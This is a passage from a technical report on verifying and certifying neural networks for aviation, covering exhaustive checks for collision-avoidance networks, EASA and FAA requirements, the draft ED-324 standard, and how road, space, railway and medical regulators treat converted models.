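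The trial is weaker evidence for a system that operates in flight, because an incorrect maintenance estimate usually leaves time for an inspection, while failing to detect another aircraft may leave no time to respond. Most of the properties also concern small changes around selected data points, so the verifier needs to consider only a small region around each one.

### Checking every possible input

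For a network with few inputs, developers can produce a proof by exhaustion by running the deployed program on every possible input in the operating domain. The proof covers the effects of rounding, operation order and compiler faults, as long as the program always gives the same output for the same input.

Manino and colleagues used this method to establish the correct answers for many of their test programs. A single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, and running the program on all of them takes 72 minutes at a million runs a second. Two such inputs would take about 585,000 years. Five 8-bit inputs, enough for a coarse version of ACAS Xu, would take 13 days.

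A safety net combines exhaustive checking with a table of corrections. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, built one for simplified, open-source versions of the ACAS X tables:

1. They trained networks to reproduce the advisories in the original tables.
2. They ran each network at every grid point in its table.
3. They stored the correct advisory for each point where the network was wrong.
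4. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point, looks there for a stored correction, and runs the network only if it finds none.

| | Horizontal advisories | Vertical advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
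| Size of all corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per advisory | 0.02 ms | 0.05 ms |

With the corrections, both systems agree with the original tables at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that the generalisation gap is therefore exactly zero on the grid, however poor the network; a worse network only makes the correction table larger. Both systems would fit in the 512 megabytes of a current flight management computer and produce each advisory in far less than the one second available.

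Those times come from a workstation, however, and the guarantee holds only for the implementation that was checked. On another processor, rounding could change the advisory where two scores are almost equal, and the correction table would not contain that point. Repeating the whole check on the aircraft's computer solves this. The check takes about half an hour for both systems at the measured speeds, and would take about two days on a computer 100 times slower.

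Rounding the inputs makes the guarantee possible, but it also changes the advisories. The grid has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced around a full circle, they are 9 degrees apart, so the system may act on a direction that is wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. The original system interpolates between grid points rather than rounding. Agreement at the grid points does not prove that the rounded advisories are still safe, so an applicant would have to show that separately.

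An earlier safety net, published by Damour and colleagues in 2021, did cover the space between grid points. They divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used formal verifiers, including Reluplex, to check each box. Wherever the verifiers could not confirm the network's advice, the system used the table. However, the verifiers' proofs apply to real-number arithmetic, while the newer approach checks only individual points but can do so on the deployed program.

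The full problem is also much larger. The simplified horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. With the full range of speeds and distances, each network would have about 1.2 billion grid points instead of 53,792. Checking them would be feasible, at about seven hours per network at the measured speed. But if the networks were still wrong at 0.35% of the points, the corrections for all 40 networks would occupy more than 2 gigabytes, even in the compact format that Christensen and colleagues suggest. The networks would have to be considerably more accurate for the corrections to fit.

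### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the input region and the property that someone has specified. Collision-avoidance networks have a complete table of correct answers, but no formula defines every image that contains an aircraft, so developers of image networks start from a labelled image and prove that small disturbances do not change the output. These proofs do not cover a new aircraft against a different cloud, because that image is not a small disturbance of any image in the test set.

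The proof can also hold for a wrong answer. If the detector misses a helicopter, a verifier may prove that it misses the helicopter under every permitted disturbance. The CIFAR-10 results therefore count only images that the network classified correctly before any disturbance.

Even then, the share of images with a proof, 66.0%, is a statistical result from 10,000 test images. If those images are an independent sample from the conditions of use, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. If they are not representative, the individual proofs remain valid, but the percentage may be wrong for images in service.

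Some researchers want to replace the statistical step as well. Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a Collins Aerospace method for evaluating generalisation with a mathematical guarantee instead of a confidence level. Any such guarantee needs some assumption about the correct answers at inputs that nobody has labelled. Suppose the network's error at a labelled point is e, and a new input lies at a distance r from it. If the network's output changes by at most K per unit of distance and the correct answer by at most L, the error at the new input is at most

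e + (K + L) · r

A verifier can supply K but not L, which is a claim about the world. For a physical quantity that depends smoothly on a few measurements, engineers may be able to justify a value for L and place labelled points close enough together to keep r small. They cannot do this for the traffic detector, because a distant aircraft may cover only a few pixels, so two almost identical images can have different correct answers.

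## What do aviation authorities and standards bodies require?

In Europe, EASA publishes a long list of objectives for applicants in advance, while in the United States, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence for each project. Both authorities give weight to tests on the deployed model, but EASA also asks for extensive evidence about how developers produced it.

### EASA's objectives

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is a concept paper, so it is not binding by itself. EASA can apply its objectives to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the authority will handle a question the existing rules do not settle. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has done this with several manufacturers and suppliers. In 2025, they expected the first approvals by the end of that year.

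The current version, Issue 02, dates from March 2024. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules) and systems that may operate with no human present. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its AI roadmap. The comment period ended in August, but in a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) still listed Issue 03 as a proposal.

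EASA prefixes its objectives with LM for learning management or IMP for implementation. For most, it adds an "anticipated means of compliance", a method it expects to accept. The table lists the objectives that determine where an applicant gathers evidence.

| Objective | What the applicant has to do | What the evidence describes |
|---|---|---|
| LM-03 | State what credit it seeks from the training environment, and qualify that environment to match | Training environment |
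| LM-04 | Provide generalisation bounds in numbers | Trained model |
| LM-06 | Record optimisations that may change behaviour, such as pruning and quantisation, and assess their effect | Trained model after optimisation |
| LM-14 | Check the expected generalisation bounds on the test data set | Trained model |
| LM-15 | Write down the description of the final model | Trained model |
| IMP-01 | Set requirements for the implementation, including tolerances between the two models' outputs | Both models |
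| IMP-04 | Identify every later transformation and the tools and hardware it needs, and validate its effect | Conversion |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has harmed the model's defined properties | Both models |
| IMP-07 | Identify how the training platform differs from the platform used to verify the inference model, and assess the effect | Both platforms |
| IMP-08 | Measure performance on the test data set | Inference model |
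| IMP-09 | Verify stability | Inference model |
| IMP-10 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Inference model |

EASA lets developers convert a network during implementation if its behaviour and performance stay unchanged within the tolerances. EASA's examples are Winograd convolution and the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format. If the conversion changes behaviour, developers have to move it back to the learning phase and evaluate the changed network there. An 8-bit conversion that alters 4% of decisions, like the one Rane measured, would belong in the learning phase. The "trained model" that developers run on the test set is then already the 8-bit network, so less can change before it is deployed on the aircraft.

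EASA does not say how large the tolerances in IMP-01 may be. The budget method of Valot and colleagues is one way to derive them from the performance requirements.

EASA relies on existing guidance for the code and the chips, with additions for problems such as memory management. It considers FPGAs and custom chips covered by the existing guidance. It says GPUs need new guidance, because parts of the chip interfere with one another in complex ways and their timing is not always predictable. A company that wants to fly with a GPU would have to agree on the evidence for the GPU separately, however well the network performs in tests.

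EASA also asks developers to confirm, for the trained model and again for the finished component, that they have evaluated performance for all pairs of ODD parameters. Testing pairs takes far less work than testing every combination. Ten conditions with three values each have only 405 pairs of values, and a single flight covers 45 of them. However, pairwise tests can miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as low sun, haze and a steep bank.

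Evidence about the deployed model continues to accumulate after approval. Applicants have to decide in advance which data the system will record in service, and set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design assumptions still hold. These checks should reveal any condition that is more common in service than in the test images.

### When tests on the target replace other evidence

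For IMP-07, EASA suggests analysing differences in, for example, mathematical libraries or training frameworks. For the traffic detector, engineers might have to explain how NVIDIA's closed libraries on a GPU cluster differ from generated C code on a certified processor, including the order of additions and the choice of convolution algorithm. They could not do this thoroughly because they could not see enough of the closed libraries.

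EASA waives IMP-07 if the applicant fully verifies the model's properties using the inference model on the target platform.

An applicant who measures accuracy on the target but runs the robustness tests on a desktop computer has not completed verification on the target, and so still has to analyse the differences. Complete verification is often practical, since at six images a second the target platform can process 100,000 robustness images in less than five hours.

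EASA takes an approach similar to DO-178C's for AI-based tools that approved organisations use in their work. Such a tool might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

The waiver covers only IMP-07, and the objectives for the trained model still apply. Applicants who don't want to qualify a GPU cluster can state under LM-03 that they seek no credit from the training environment, which leaves nothing to qualify. But EASA still expects performance, stability, robustness and generalisation results for the trained model, and those results normally come from that same environment.

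Issue 02 does not explain how to resolve this. Either a small, reviewable forward-pass program or results carried back from the inference model could resolve it, but EASA lists neither among its anticipated means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the guidance as a preference for relying little on the training environment and focusing on the fixed inference model. Their interpretation supports a flexible answer but does not bind EASA.

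### Models bought from a supplier

Some applicants will buy a trained network instead of developing one. EASA distinguishes between models that the applicant still has to convert to inference form and models that arrive in that form, for example as a software library that the supplier has already verified on a target platform.

| Objectives | Applicant converts the model | Model arrives in inference form |
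|---|---|---|
| LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11: training environment, generalisation bounds, training records | Supplier's documents, or the full objectives if these are insufficient | The same |
| LM-09, LM-10 and LM-12 to LM-15: verification and description of the trained model | Apply | Do not apply |
| IMP-01 to IMP-05: conversion and implementation | Apply | Do not apply |
| IMP-06 to IMP-11: verification of the inference model | Apply | Apply |

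For a model in inference form, tests on the deployed version thus replace most of the verification of the trained model. The applicant still has to build a suitable test data set. This matters because the supplier's generalisation bound holds for the supplier's data. A detector trained on images from small drones may have an excellent bound and still perform poorly on images from an airliner's camera.

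IMP-06 is awkward to apply here because the applicant has to verify that conversion did not harm the model's properties, but the supplier did the conversion and may never release the original model. The applicant can list the properties it needs and test the delivered version for each. To check a tolerance as well, it would need the original model's outputs on an agreed set of images, and it could ask for these in the purchase contract.

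EASA also wants applicants to analyse and deactivate any functions of a bought-in model that they will not use. In conventional software, a developer can often disable the code for an unused function, but a general detector that recognises both boats and aircraft uses largely the same weights for both. The applicant can discard every "boat" output, but this deactivates nothing inside the network, and the detection of any aircraft misclassified as a boat would be discarded too.

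The rules for moving an approved network to a new computer follow a similar division. EASA expects no change to the LM evidence, so the applicant can take credit for it from the earlier project, but all implementation objectives (IMP-01 to IMP-11) apply again. This works well if the LM evidence describes the trained model. A generalisation bound from a test on the old computer applies only to the old inference model, so the applicant first has to transfer it to the new one.

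### The missing generalisation check

Most properties of the trained model have a matching objective for the inference model. IMP-08 repeats the performance test of LM-09, IMP-09 the stability checks of LM-12, and IMP-10 the robustness checks of LM-13. No IMP objective repeats LM-14, the check of the generalisation bounds.

EASA may regard generalisation as one of the properties that IMP-06 protects. But applicants list the protected properties themselves, and EASA does not say that the list must include generalisation. EASA's wording is also unclear about whether the "complete verification" that waives IMP-07 includes generalisation. If it does, an applicant who omits generalisation would lose the waiver.

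An applicant can close this gap with little extra work, because IMP-08 already requires running the test set on the inference model. If the images are independent and representative, Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to the result to bound the error in service. It would be sensible to add generalisation to the IMP-06 list and report this bound with the IMP-08 result.

If an applicant derives the LM-04 bound from a large test set, checking it under LM-14 on the same images would only repeat the calculation. A real check needs a second test set, which Issue 02 does not require.

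EASA's robustness objectives for the trained model and the inference model also differ in part. For the trained model, EASA suggests testing with inputs designed to mislead the network. For the inference model, it mentions edge cases, corner cases and inputs from outside the ODD, but not misleading inputs. Conversion can make the network vulnerable to new misleading inputs, so an applicant should repeat the tests with such inputs on the target.

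### What changed from Issue 01

Many papers on certification still cite the numbering in EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, which appeared in December 2021 and covered only systems that assist a human. The table lists the changes that affect the two models.

| Subject | Issue 01 (2021) | Issue 02 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | LM-04 asks for "guarantees" | LM-04 asks for "bounds" |
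| Check on the test set | LM-13 | LM-14 |
| Description of the trained model | No separate objective | LM-15, with validation under IMP-02 |
| Tolerances between the two models' outputs | Not among the listed requirements | IMP-01 |
| Preservation of properties | IMP-04 | IMP-06 |
| Platform differences | IMP-05, for hardware | IMP-07, for hardware and software |
| Stability and robustness of the inference model | IMP-08, for both together | IMP-09 and IMP-10 |
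| Bought-in models | No section of their own | Separate rules |

The waiver for complete verification on the target was already in Issue 01, so it is a settled part of EASA's approach. The additions matter most to applicants who want to reuse results from the trained model. It is hard to check that the conversion did no harm without a description and a tolerance, which let another team build the inference model and measure whether its outputs stay within the tolerance.

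IMP-07 also had to be extended to software, because two programs on the same chip can use different convolution algorithms, and comparing only the hardware would not reveal the difference.

### The draft industry standard

Both EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C for conventional software, and a concept paper from one authority cannot fill the same role for machine learning. In 2019 the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write an equivalent standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft, which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic management.

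The draft's basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers treat it as a single entity for assurance. For the traffic detector, the constituent could be the network plus the software that normalises the colours and cuts the image into tiles. Assurance would then also cover differences in how the aircraft's software prepares the tiles.

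The ML model description connects the two halves of the W-shaped process. After that point, the existing standards apply unchanged, DO-178C to the software and DO-254 to the electronics.

EASA gives no means of compliance for LM-15, so it is still unclear in practice which of Valot and colleagues' four levels of detail the description has to reach. The tolerance has to cover more when the description specifies less.

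Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers can verify the fidelity of the implemented model only after integration, not on individual pieces of software or hardware. Suppose an FPGA runs most of the traffic detector's layers and a processor computes the final boxes. Each part can pass its own tests, but only the two together produce a box that engineers can compare with the trained model's.

The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also stops at level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and an applicant cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment leads to either. The level C limit excludes the traffic detector as Cima and colleagues analysed it, even with a pilot on board, because a silent failure near other traffic is Hazardous and calls for level B. To use the standard,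 the applicant would have to change the design, for instance by adding a monitor that reliably warns the crew when the detector fails.

Redundancy may help less for machine learning than for conventional equipment. Developers can often assign a lower level to a part if an independent part guards against its failures, but EASA does not currently accept such reductions for items within a machine-learning component. It attributes its own limit at level C to little experience with the guidance and a lack of methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It intends to review the limit as experience grows.

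In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish the standard, ED-324, in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target for the committee's report on use cases is 30 June 2027, about a year later than planned. If the committee meets both dates, applicants will have the standard six months before they have examples of how to apply it from the committee.

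### From guidance to regulation

EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents them as its response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The Act affects aviation mainly through changes to aviation legislation.

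The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on Issue 02 of the concept paper. The LM and IMP objectives are therefore a good guide to what binding rules may contain, though the wording can still change.

AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, meant to apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the second proposal had still not appeared by September. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses.

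The delay to ED-324 also affects EASA's rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main concern about the standard was whether it would be ready in time to support the rulemaking. EASA published its proposal more than a year before the standard's current target date, so it had to write the first version without a finished industry standard.

### The FAA's approach

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down and "standards-first", and the FAA's approach bottom-up and "applications-first". The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety keeps the existing certification process wherever it is adequate and starts with low-criticality functions. Initial approvals are for "learned" AI, whose weights no longer change, and not for "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service. For anything new, the FAA and the applicant agree on a means of compliance in a project-specific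 document called an Issue Paper.

The main example is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests a suitable altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The company chose this function partly because the stakes are low. It is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

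Collins sent the FAA a paper describing the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could meet the airworthiness rules. The resulting Issue Paper has been approved and applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The network had to meet all the usual requirements, even though it is only one part of a larger piece of software.

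The agreement shows that the FAA can approve a means of compliance for a neural network, but this was an easy case. The original algorithm can compute a reference answer for as many inputs as the developers want, so they do not have to label anything by hand. EASA recognises the same advantage and allows test sets made entirely of simulated data for networks that imitate an accurate existing model. No algorithm can supply the correct answers for the traffic detector's images, so the agreement gives little indication of how the FAA would judge whether a set of photographs is representative.

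In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that an applicant should turn into requirements. It expects specific evidence that the deployed system meets them. The last column gives the closest EASA objective for the inference model.

| FAA characteristic | Meaning | Closest EASA objective |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | IMP-08 |
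| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its ODD | IMP-10 and IMP-11 |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | None (LM-04 and LM-14 cover the trained model) |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | None (LM-04 covers the trained model) |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | IMP-09 |
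| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | DM-08, which concerns the data sets |

A generalisation bound gives the expected error and the confidence in it. The FAA wants both for the deployed system, while EASA, in its objectives, asks for them only for the trained model. An applicant seeking approval from both agencies should therefore calculate the bound on the inference model, whatever else it does for EASA.

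Because of the same preference, the FAA is concerned that the draft of ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed product. The committee partly addressed this concern in its presentation to the FAA, where it described the standard as performance-based, with requirements set for the whole system, and treated a deployed model as software that is either correct or not. But the standard is still a set of process objectives.

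Disagreement between the authorities is expensive for applicants. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three applicant companies, warn that duplicate certification could cost enough to rule out machine learning altogether. They recommend finishing the common standard, running joint pilot projects and using the existing agreement under which each authority can accept the other's findings. Until then, they advise companies to build components that can satisfy whichever authority's requirement is stricter. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reported in June that the leaders of both agencies would regularly review progress on certification pathways and flight deck automation.

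### Objections to the European guidance

Researchers complain that EASA tells developers what to achieve but not how. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods meet the objectives for concepts such as the ODD. EASA's anticipated means of compliance include some statistical tests and ways of deriving bounds, but rely on case-by-case assessment and expert judgement for completeness and representativeness. The MLEAP project, which EASA expected to fill many of these gaps, found no reliable general method either. Fixed methods might have been worse, since an authority could have required a generalisation measure that later proved to favour the worse of two networks.

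Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, as objecting to "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track. The association adds that calling a system AI does not justify a lower level of control. Tests on the deployed model would not satisfy this objection by themselves, because they work without any knowledge of what happens inside the network. EASA responds by also requiring explanations, both for the engineers who investigate errors and for the crew who use the output. Where full insight is impossible, it expects additional safety measures.

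EASA mentions, among other methods for verifying that a model's properties have survived conversion, running the same test data on the original and converted models and "obtaining the same results". That could mean the same average score or the same output for every image. Rane's 8-bit ResNet-50 would pass the first test but fail the second, so an applicant should compare individual outputs.

A converted model that matches the trained one on every test image could still overflow on a rare image in flight, so matching outputs may not be enough. Valot and colleagues' doubt about test data chosen to represent normal flights applies here too.

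EASA's guidance partly addresses this. For IMP-06, EASA expects applicants to need specific verification methods, such as formal ones, and IMP-09 and IMP-10 add tests with noise, edge cases and inputs from outside the ODD. But EASA acknowledges that formal methods are so far limited to local evaluations, which cover small regions around particular inputs. For a large image network, the practical approach is to compare both models' outputs on the test set and on additional unlabelled images chosen to produce large deviations.

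## How do cars, spacecraft, railways and medical devices handle the same problem?

Other regulated industries also expect developers to test a network in the form that will run, but their rules for conversion are less detailed than aviation's, and most are voluntary. In each industry, developers need to know which version of the model to test, what to show after conversion, and what to do when they later change the model.

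### Road vehicles

Car makers work with three related standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means protection against harm from malfunctions such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that cannot recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. This specification is voluntary, but a company that claims to conform to it must meet its requirements.

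*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows how the standards apply to a network that estimates the charge left in a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then release gas into the passenger compartment. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network, and ISO 26262 covers the conventional software around it, including a monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. The system does not need ISO 21448 because it has no complex sensors such as cameras.

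Skoglund and colleagues test the network by feeding it disturbed sensor values. They look for typical sensor failures, including estimates that stay stuck at one value or are always off by the same amount. Conversion could cause both errors, because clipping might hold the estimate fixed while the battery continues to charge, and biased rounding might shift every estimate in one direction. Running the same disturbed inputs through the trained and converted networks would show whether conversion was responsible.

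ISO 26262 covers compiler faults, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers a network that loses small road signs through 8-bit rounding. Either problem can make a car miss the same sign. The teams working to each standard may each assume the other is checking the conversion to the deployed model, and so leave it unchecked.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify the differences between the development environment and the target execution environment, evaluate how these could affect safety, and define countermeasures where necessary. Hawkins (2025) lists this among the design requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. It closely resembles EASA's objective on platform differences, but Hawkins lists no waiver for developers who verify everything on the target.

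Developers also have to test each AI component that can run on its own, then the integrated AI system, and finally confirm that the AI system meets its safety requirements as part of the larger vehicle system. The last step involves the inference model, but the component tests could still use the trained model, so developers should record which version they tested.

The August 2024 ISO draft has an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. One part of the annex covers the target environment. Its topics include demonstrating safety in that environment, optimising a network's parameters, analysing differences, and knowledge distillation, in which developers train a smaller network to imitate a larger one.

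### A stop-sign detector and the AMLAS method

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins combines the requirements for missed signs, false detections and position into one score, the mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90.

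Developers train the network on part of a set of about 52,000 images from German roads, after removing images of signs that the United Kingdom does not use. The vehicle's camera differs from the one that took these images, but Hawkins accepts the difference because the two perform comparably and have the same resolution. A separate team prepares the verification images. In simulated haze, the chosen network scores at least 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

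Hawkins does not convert the network for the vehicle, and assumes that others deal with hardware failures and systematic faults in the computer that runs the network. Conversion could change the result because the trained network has little or no margin at the haze limit. If conversion lowered the score there by 0.01, the vehicle would have to stop relying on the network at a lower haze level.

The combined score is also a weak check on conversion. A converted network could place its boxes slightly better and miss slightly more signs without changing the score. The separate limit for missed signs is weak too, because it applies to an average over frames. If conversion made the network miss one of 100 stop signs in every frame where it appears, the detection rate would fall by only about one percentage point. Developers should therefore compare the original and converted networks sign by sign.

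The example has much in common with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS is voluntary and suits any industry. Its six stages cover safety scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the fifth, a team verifies the trained model on data the developers have not used. In the sixth, engineers integrate the model into the larger system and test it there.

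This separation makes each test's purpose clear, but if developers quantise the network between the two stages, the verification evidence describes the wrong model. They can avoid this by quantising before verification, much as EASA sends conversions that change a network's behaviour back to the learning phase. The stop-sign example corresponds to the first five stages.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. It also covers data collection from vehicles on the road and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, the structured case linking the evidence to the claim that the system is safe. A retrained network has new weights, so developers would also have to reassess its conversion.

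### Space

European space agencies and companies write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) offers guidance but no binding requirements, and each project still sets its own rules for machine learning.

The handbook excludes category A software, which includes software whose failure could be catastrophic with nothing else to prevent the harm. It covers category B, where a failure could also be catastrophic but hardware, category A software or an operating procedure protects against the harm. In one example, a network estimates the distance to another spacecraft during a rendezvous. A Kalman filter, which is a conventional algorithm, calculates the range the distance should fall within, and the spacecraft can abandon the approach if the network's estimate is outside that range.

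ECSS advises against using one machine-learning model to guard against the failures of another. Model conversion is another reason to avoid this, because two networks that went through the same faulty converter could fail together.

ECSS gives the clearest description outside aviation of what to test after conversion. Developers first evaluate the trained model. After pruning, quantising or otherwise optimising it, they can repeat all the evaluations and tests to check that any loss of performance is acceptable. If they optimised the model on a development machine, they can test it again on the target hardware, where they also measure execution time, memory use and power consumption.

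If the optimised network performs too poorly, developers can try another optimisation, simulate the effects of quantisation during training, or return to an earlier stage and choose a different network. For software in categories B and C, ECSS also advises them to consider whether the inference engine, the program that runs the network, needs qualification or a compensating measure.

The handbook describes two research tools, TensorFuzz and DeepEvolution, that have tested converted networks by generating new inputs and searching for cases in which a network and its quantised version disagree. ECSS reports that DeepEvolution was better at finding them. Like the searches for compiler faults, these tests do not measure how often faults occur in service, and they are research demonstrations, not applications for approval. The helicopter networks that Valot and colleagues ran on an embedded processor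 are a more complete example of verifying a converted model, but they come from aviation.

Spacecraft have a further problem, because radiation can change a weight in memory after all the tests are over. ECSS suggests simulating this by flipping individual bits in the model's parameters. The effect depends heavily on the number format:

| Format | Stored weight | Weight after the most damaging single flip |
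|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.3 | About 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer with a step of 1/127 | 0.2992 | About −0.71 |

The 8-bit version limits the damage from a bit flip because it cannot represent very large numbers. Bit-flip tests on a 32-bit trained model are therefore poor evidence about an 8-bit deployed one.

Once the system is in operation, ECSS recommends keeping the original model, earlier stable versions or both, alongside the optimised version. If the network misses a docking target in a recorded image, engineers can run the image through both the original and optimised models. If only the optimised model fails, they would suspect the conversion, but if both fail, the cause is more likely to be the training data or a worn camera.

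ECSS also recommends retraining on the ground and introducing a new version gradually. In a shadow deployment, the new version runs alongside the old one, but the spacecraft uses only the old version's outputs. In a canary deployment, the new version handles a small share of the cases at first. A shadow deployment is the better test of a conversion, because both versions receive real inputs on the real hardware, and faults in the new weights or the conversion can't affect the spacecraft. However, it requires enough computing power to run both networks.

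An ESA project aims to extend the handbook with a framework for verifying machine learning. It applies the framework to finding anomalies in satellite telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth.

### Railways and general industry

Railway engineers have long used one program to check another. ECSS cites a 1991 paper on Elektra, an electronic interlocking system that controlled signals and points so that trains could not take conflicting routes. A separate set of rules checked each command from the main logic. This arrangement resembles the monitors that engineers now put around neural networks, although neither part of Elektra was a neural network.

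For conventional software, European railway companies use EN 50716, published in 2023 to replace EN 50128. Much of the railway work on neural networks has taken place in research projects. Siemens led one of these, the German project safe.trAIn, which worked on a safety case for driverless regional trains that use machine learning to detect obstacles.

The railway software standards build on the approach of IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety in industry. Railway developers can also draw on ISO/IEC TR 5469, which explains how to apply that approach to AI. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

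The report divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle class I entirely with existing safety standards, while class II needs additional methods. For class III, no sufficient methods were known when the report came out. One system can contain more than one class. For example, the C++ library that performs a network's calculations may belong to class I and the network itself to class II or III.

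Under this scheme, conventional standards cover the executable code and the software that translates the model into it. This approach is reasonable for a C compiler but harder to apply to deep-learning compilers and closed GPU libraries. A converter can also round every number exactly as its specification requires and still change the network's decision, which a conventional check may miss.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes every element involved in creating and running a model in its safety considerations, and its list of typical elements does not separate training from inference. EASA, by contrast, gives applicants the option of not seeking credit from the training environment. For quantisation and pruning, TR 5469 calls for careful analysis of the risk of performance loss but sets no tolerance. When developers build a model in repeated cycles, it advises regression validation, which checks that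 a new version can still do what the old one could.

The report suggests pruning as a defence against tampered training data. Developers remove neurons that respond weakly to normal inputs, then test the network again. But a neuron that is almost always inactive may be the one that recognises a person on the track at night, so the repeated test has to include rare conditions.

A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow the report. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain requirements. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

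### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a complete device rather than a trained network alone. Its quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require manufacturers to validate representative product, such as initial production units. For software that marks possible fractures on X-rays, manufacturers must therefore validate the version hospitals will install, including the converted network. Because the rules cover every kind of medical device, they don't specify how much a converted network may differ from the trained one.

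The FDA also publishes guidance specifically for AI. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft that covers a device from development to management after release. The FDA has put the final version on an agenda's B-list, which is for lower-priority topics.

The FDA's most distinctive contribution is a way to review planned changes to a device in advance. The FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that such a plan describes which changes a manufacturer will make to an AI-enabled device and how it will assess them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The guidance is not legally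 enforceable, but this permission comes from a 2022 amendment to US law.

For the fracture detector, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new X-rays if the software still finds at least 95% of fractures in a test. Each retrained network also has to be converted. Rane found that different calibration images can change a network's decisions, so the plan should keep the conversion settings the same and apply the 95% minimum to the converted version. Manufacturers also need to know which version each hospital runs. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA had added a section on version control when it first finalised the guidance in December 2024.

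Each update gives a bad network another chance to pass the test, so a plan that allows many updates needs a stricter test for each one.

### How the requirements compare with aviation's

| Field and document | Status | Version to test | After conversion | After a later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: EASA guidance | Concept paper, 2024, applied project by project | Trained and inference models | Show that properties survive within stated tolerances | For a new computer, meet all implementation objectives again |
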